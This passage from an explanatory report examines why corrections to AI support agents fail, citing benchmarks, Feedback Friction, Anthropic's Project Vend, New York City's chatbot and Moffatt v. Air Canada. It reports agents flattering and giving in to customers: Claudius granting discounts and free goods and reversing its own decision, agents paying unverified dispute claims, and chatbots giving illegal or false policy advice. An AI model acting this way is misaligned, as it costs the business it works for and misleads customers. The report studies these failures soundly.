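Customers rarely describe a problem the way the reviewer did. To test whether different wording affects the model itself, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase each task's instructions in five ways and compared the results with those from the original wording. Many of the 15 models did noticeably worse on the paraphrases, though they handled technical faults such as tool timeouts well. GPT-5.5 did no worse on the airline tasks when they were paraphrased.

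With the best current models, rewording is therefore probably more of a problem for the search than for the model. A model that would understand "Could you send one to my sister?" can't apply the shipping memory if the search doesn't retrieve it. When the agent writes its own search queries, what the search finds also depends on the model. With the same search engine, Claude Opus 4.5 found 57% of the banking documents it needed, while GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off found 28%.

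A customer's request can also lead the agent to search for the wrong thing. In one of Shi and colleagues' tasks, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the bank to freeze a card, but the bank's rules require the agent to cancel it. An agent that searches only for how to freeze a card may never find that rule. The reviewer can reduce this risk by describing both the situation (a lost card) and the request (a freeze) in the memory.

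Switching to another language is a bigger change. Yano and colleagues translated the policies, tools and conversations into Japanese, and most models did worse on tasks that were otherwise unchanged. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 95.1% to 85.4% on these airline tasks but rose from 82.5% to 85.4% on the shop tasks. A business that serves customers in several languages should therefore test important corrections in each one.

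### Long conversations

An agent has more opportunities to lose a correction in a long conversation. In the rule-following tests that Kutomanov summarises, models became less likely to follow several rules as a conversation went on. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, so a system has to shorten long conversations, which can remove retrieved text altogether. Shi and colleagues' program removed the oldest quarter of the search results whenever the text grew too long, and left a note that the agent could search again. This happened in only 1 to 3% of runs, and only with the model that searched most. But a correction retrieved in the second message is among the first things such a system removes, and the agent will then apply it again only if something prompts another search.

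Long conversations also tend to contain several requests. Yao and colleagues examined 36 of GPT-4o's failures in the shop and found that in 19% of them the agent had done only part of the job. One customer wanted a wrong address corrected in all their orders, but the agent stopped after checking one. An agent can also apply a correction to only part of the job. If a customer reports a broken vase and a broken lamp, the agent may correctly refund the vase without a return and then ask for the lamp back.

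### A new model, policy or tool

Corrections can also stop working when something around them changes, most clearly when the agent moves to a new language model, after which Sierra says "all bets are off". Changing the settings of the same model can also be enough. When given the right banking documents, GPT-5.2 passed 32.7% of tasks when it reasoned at length and 15.7% with reasoning turned off. A vendor that turns down reasoning to make replies faster could therefore weaken many corrections even though the model's name stays the same. A more expensive model doesn't necessarily follow the documents better either. Gemini 3 Flash passed 36.3% of the tasks and the larger Gemini 3 Pro passed 33.3%, though a gap that small could be due to chance. The business should rerun its regression tests after any such change.

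A correction can cause harm if it persists after the policy behind it changes. The agent keeps applying the old rule, as some did in Devanathan and colleagues' simulated support desks, and still passes every regression test for that rule. A reviewer who looks only for relapses will miss the problem because the agent is still following the correction as intended. A review date on each correction would help, as would a link to the policy it depends on.

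The business's own software changes too. When Rabanser and colleagues renamed data fields and changed date formats in the airline's tools, GPT-5.5 kept 92% of its original success rate. The test had only 26 tasks, so the drop could be due to chance. Still, an engineer who renames a field in the order system may not realise that a correction refers to it by its old name.

### Models that resist correct feedback

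Models sometimes repeat a mistake even after receiving clear, correct feedback. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models up to ten attempts at each question in maths, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, another model explained what had gone wrong. This second model had the correct answer and, for some tasks, the full solution, but it wasn't allowed to reveal the answer.

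Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four attempts, then levelled off below what the models could have reached by using all the good feedback. The researchers examined the questions that two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet still got wrong at the end. In 63 to 100% of these, depending on the subject, the model had failed to use clear and accurate feedback. In most of the rest, the feedback was poor. On multiple-choice questions, models often chose the same one or two options again after feedback had shown they were wrong.

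Detailed feedback worked better than a simple verdict. On competition maths, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73% when it received explanations, compared with about 47% when it was told only that its answer was wrong. This supports asking reviewers to write what the agent should have done rather than just give a thumbs down.

The researchers couldn't explain the resistance. It didn't increase with a model's confidence, the familiarity of the topic or the number of steps in the problem. Different models also got stuck on different questions, so a correction that works well on one model may fail on its replacement. All the models did worst at multiplying ordinary numbers using the rules of a different number system, and none got more than 20% right after ten attempts. This was partly because the feedback on this task was weaker, but the result suggests that a strong habit is hard to override with an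 explanation.

These were early-2025 models solving puzzles, and unlike the feedback model, a reviewer can state the right answer in a correction. Even with corrections that could do this, the agents in Tablan and colleagues' banking experiment sometimes failed tasks they had already solved.

### Customers who press for exceptions

A customer can undo a correction by contradicting it. In one of Shi and colleagues' banking tasks, the agent files a dispute over a transaction and receives a system message that the case is under review. The customer then asks for the money, claiming that the bank has approved all the disputes. Many agents paid without checking the claim. This kind of misplaced trust caused only about 4% of the failures, but each one can cost the business money.

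Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment in which an agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes and even free goods. One of them questioned its 25% discount for Anthropic employees, since they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this "an excellent point" and, after more discussion, announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

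Anthropic doesn't say why the decision failed to last. Claudius had to keep notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once. It may not have recorded the decision, may not have checked its notes when the next customer asked, or may have seen the decision and given in anyway. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. An agent that agrees with feedback during a conversation hasn't necessarily stored it. If a reviewer tells an agent in a test chat to stop offering discounts, the reviewer still has to save the correction, even if the agent promises to comply.

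In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase, which used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius now had better instructions, a system for tracking customers and an inventory list that showed what it had paid for each item. Another AI agent acted as its manager and had to approve its financial decisions.

After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. These cost the shop an item's full price, while a discount would have cost only part of it. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, so Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money despite the manager. A business that corrects its agent's discounts should also monitor refunds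 and credits, because the same generosity can reappear there.

Fixed procedures helped more. Claudius had to check the price and delivery time of a new product with its research tools before quoting them. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both were more realistic. Anthropic counts this requirement among the most effective changes, and says that better prompts also reduced unwise discounts.

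The experiment can't show how much any one change achieved, because the models, tools and instructions all changed over the same period. The employees who shopped there had also grown tired of pressing for deals. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try the shop, the reporters found new ways to get free goods.

### New York City's business chatbot

New York City spent nearly two years trying to improve a chatbot that gave illegal advice. According to THE CITY (2024), the city launched it in October 2023 to help business owners and promised trusted information from more than 2,000 web pages. In March 2024, the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot was telling businesses to break the law. Wilkins, writing for Futurism, reports that it told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and said a shop could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids.

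Mayor Eric Adams admitted that the answers were "wrong in some areas" but kept the chatbot online (Associated Press, 2024). He argued that it needed real-world use to improve, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). The city also added a warning to the page that visitors should double-check the answers and not treat them as legal or professional advice.

The Markup (2026) found in January that the city had improved some of the chatbot's answers but also seemed to have limited the questions it would accept. By then, visitors had to accept the chatbot's limitations before using it. Nobody seems to have published its error rates before and after these changes, so it is unclear how many wrong answers the city corrected. Refusing more questions also reduces wrong answers, and is the right choice for some legal questions, but it doesn't help a business owner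 who needs to know whether a shop can refuse cash.

In remarks about the city's budget gap, Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and announced plans to close it, TechRadar reports. He put the cost at around half a million dollars. According to StateScoop, building its foundations alone had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026.

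### Refunds and legal responsibility

Some vendors promise compensation when their agents make mistakes. Lorikeet, which sells support agents for regulated industries, launched a review tool called Coach on 29 January 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Lorikeet launches Coach*, 2026). Coach scores every conversation against criteria the business can customise. In *Launching Lorikeet Coach*, Hind promises that if a conversation handled by Lorikeet's agent fails this review, Lorikeet will refund its charge for that conversation.

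The refund promise gives Lorikeet a financial reason to improve its agent, but it doesn't make any particular correction more reliable. The refund also depends on Lorikeet's own tool, Coach, detecting the error. If the agent gets 100 conversations wrong and Coach detects 70, the business still pays for the other 30. Lorikeet saves money when Coach is lenient, although the business limits this by setting the standards. As with auto-review, people at the business should therefore read a random sample of the conversations that passed.

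Hind says that Coach can also detect answers that contradict the knowledge base, and that because the tool reads everything, a business can report "with certainty" that it meets its obligations. The claim of certainty is too strong, as is Decagon's promise that nothing will be missed.

The refund covers only what the business paid Lorikeet, while a wrong answer can cost far more. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told a customer that travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket. Another page on the airline's website said that they couldn't claim it after travelling, and Air Canada refused to pay. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for the chatbot's statement and ordered it to pay about C$800. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

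The tribunal also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. This suggests that a warning like New York's, which told visitors to double-check every answer, might not protect a business that gives wrong information about its own policies. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, which could rule differently, especially if the warning is prominent.

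It makes little difference to the customer with the broken parcel whether the search missed the new returns rule or the model ignored it. If the agent promises a refund that the business doesn't owe, the customer will claim it from the business. The vendor's contract with the business determines whether the vendor must share the cost. A refund of the vendor's charge for one conversation would cover very little of it.
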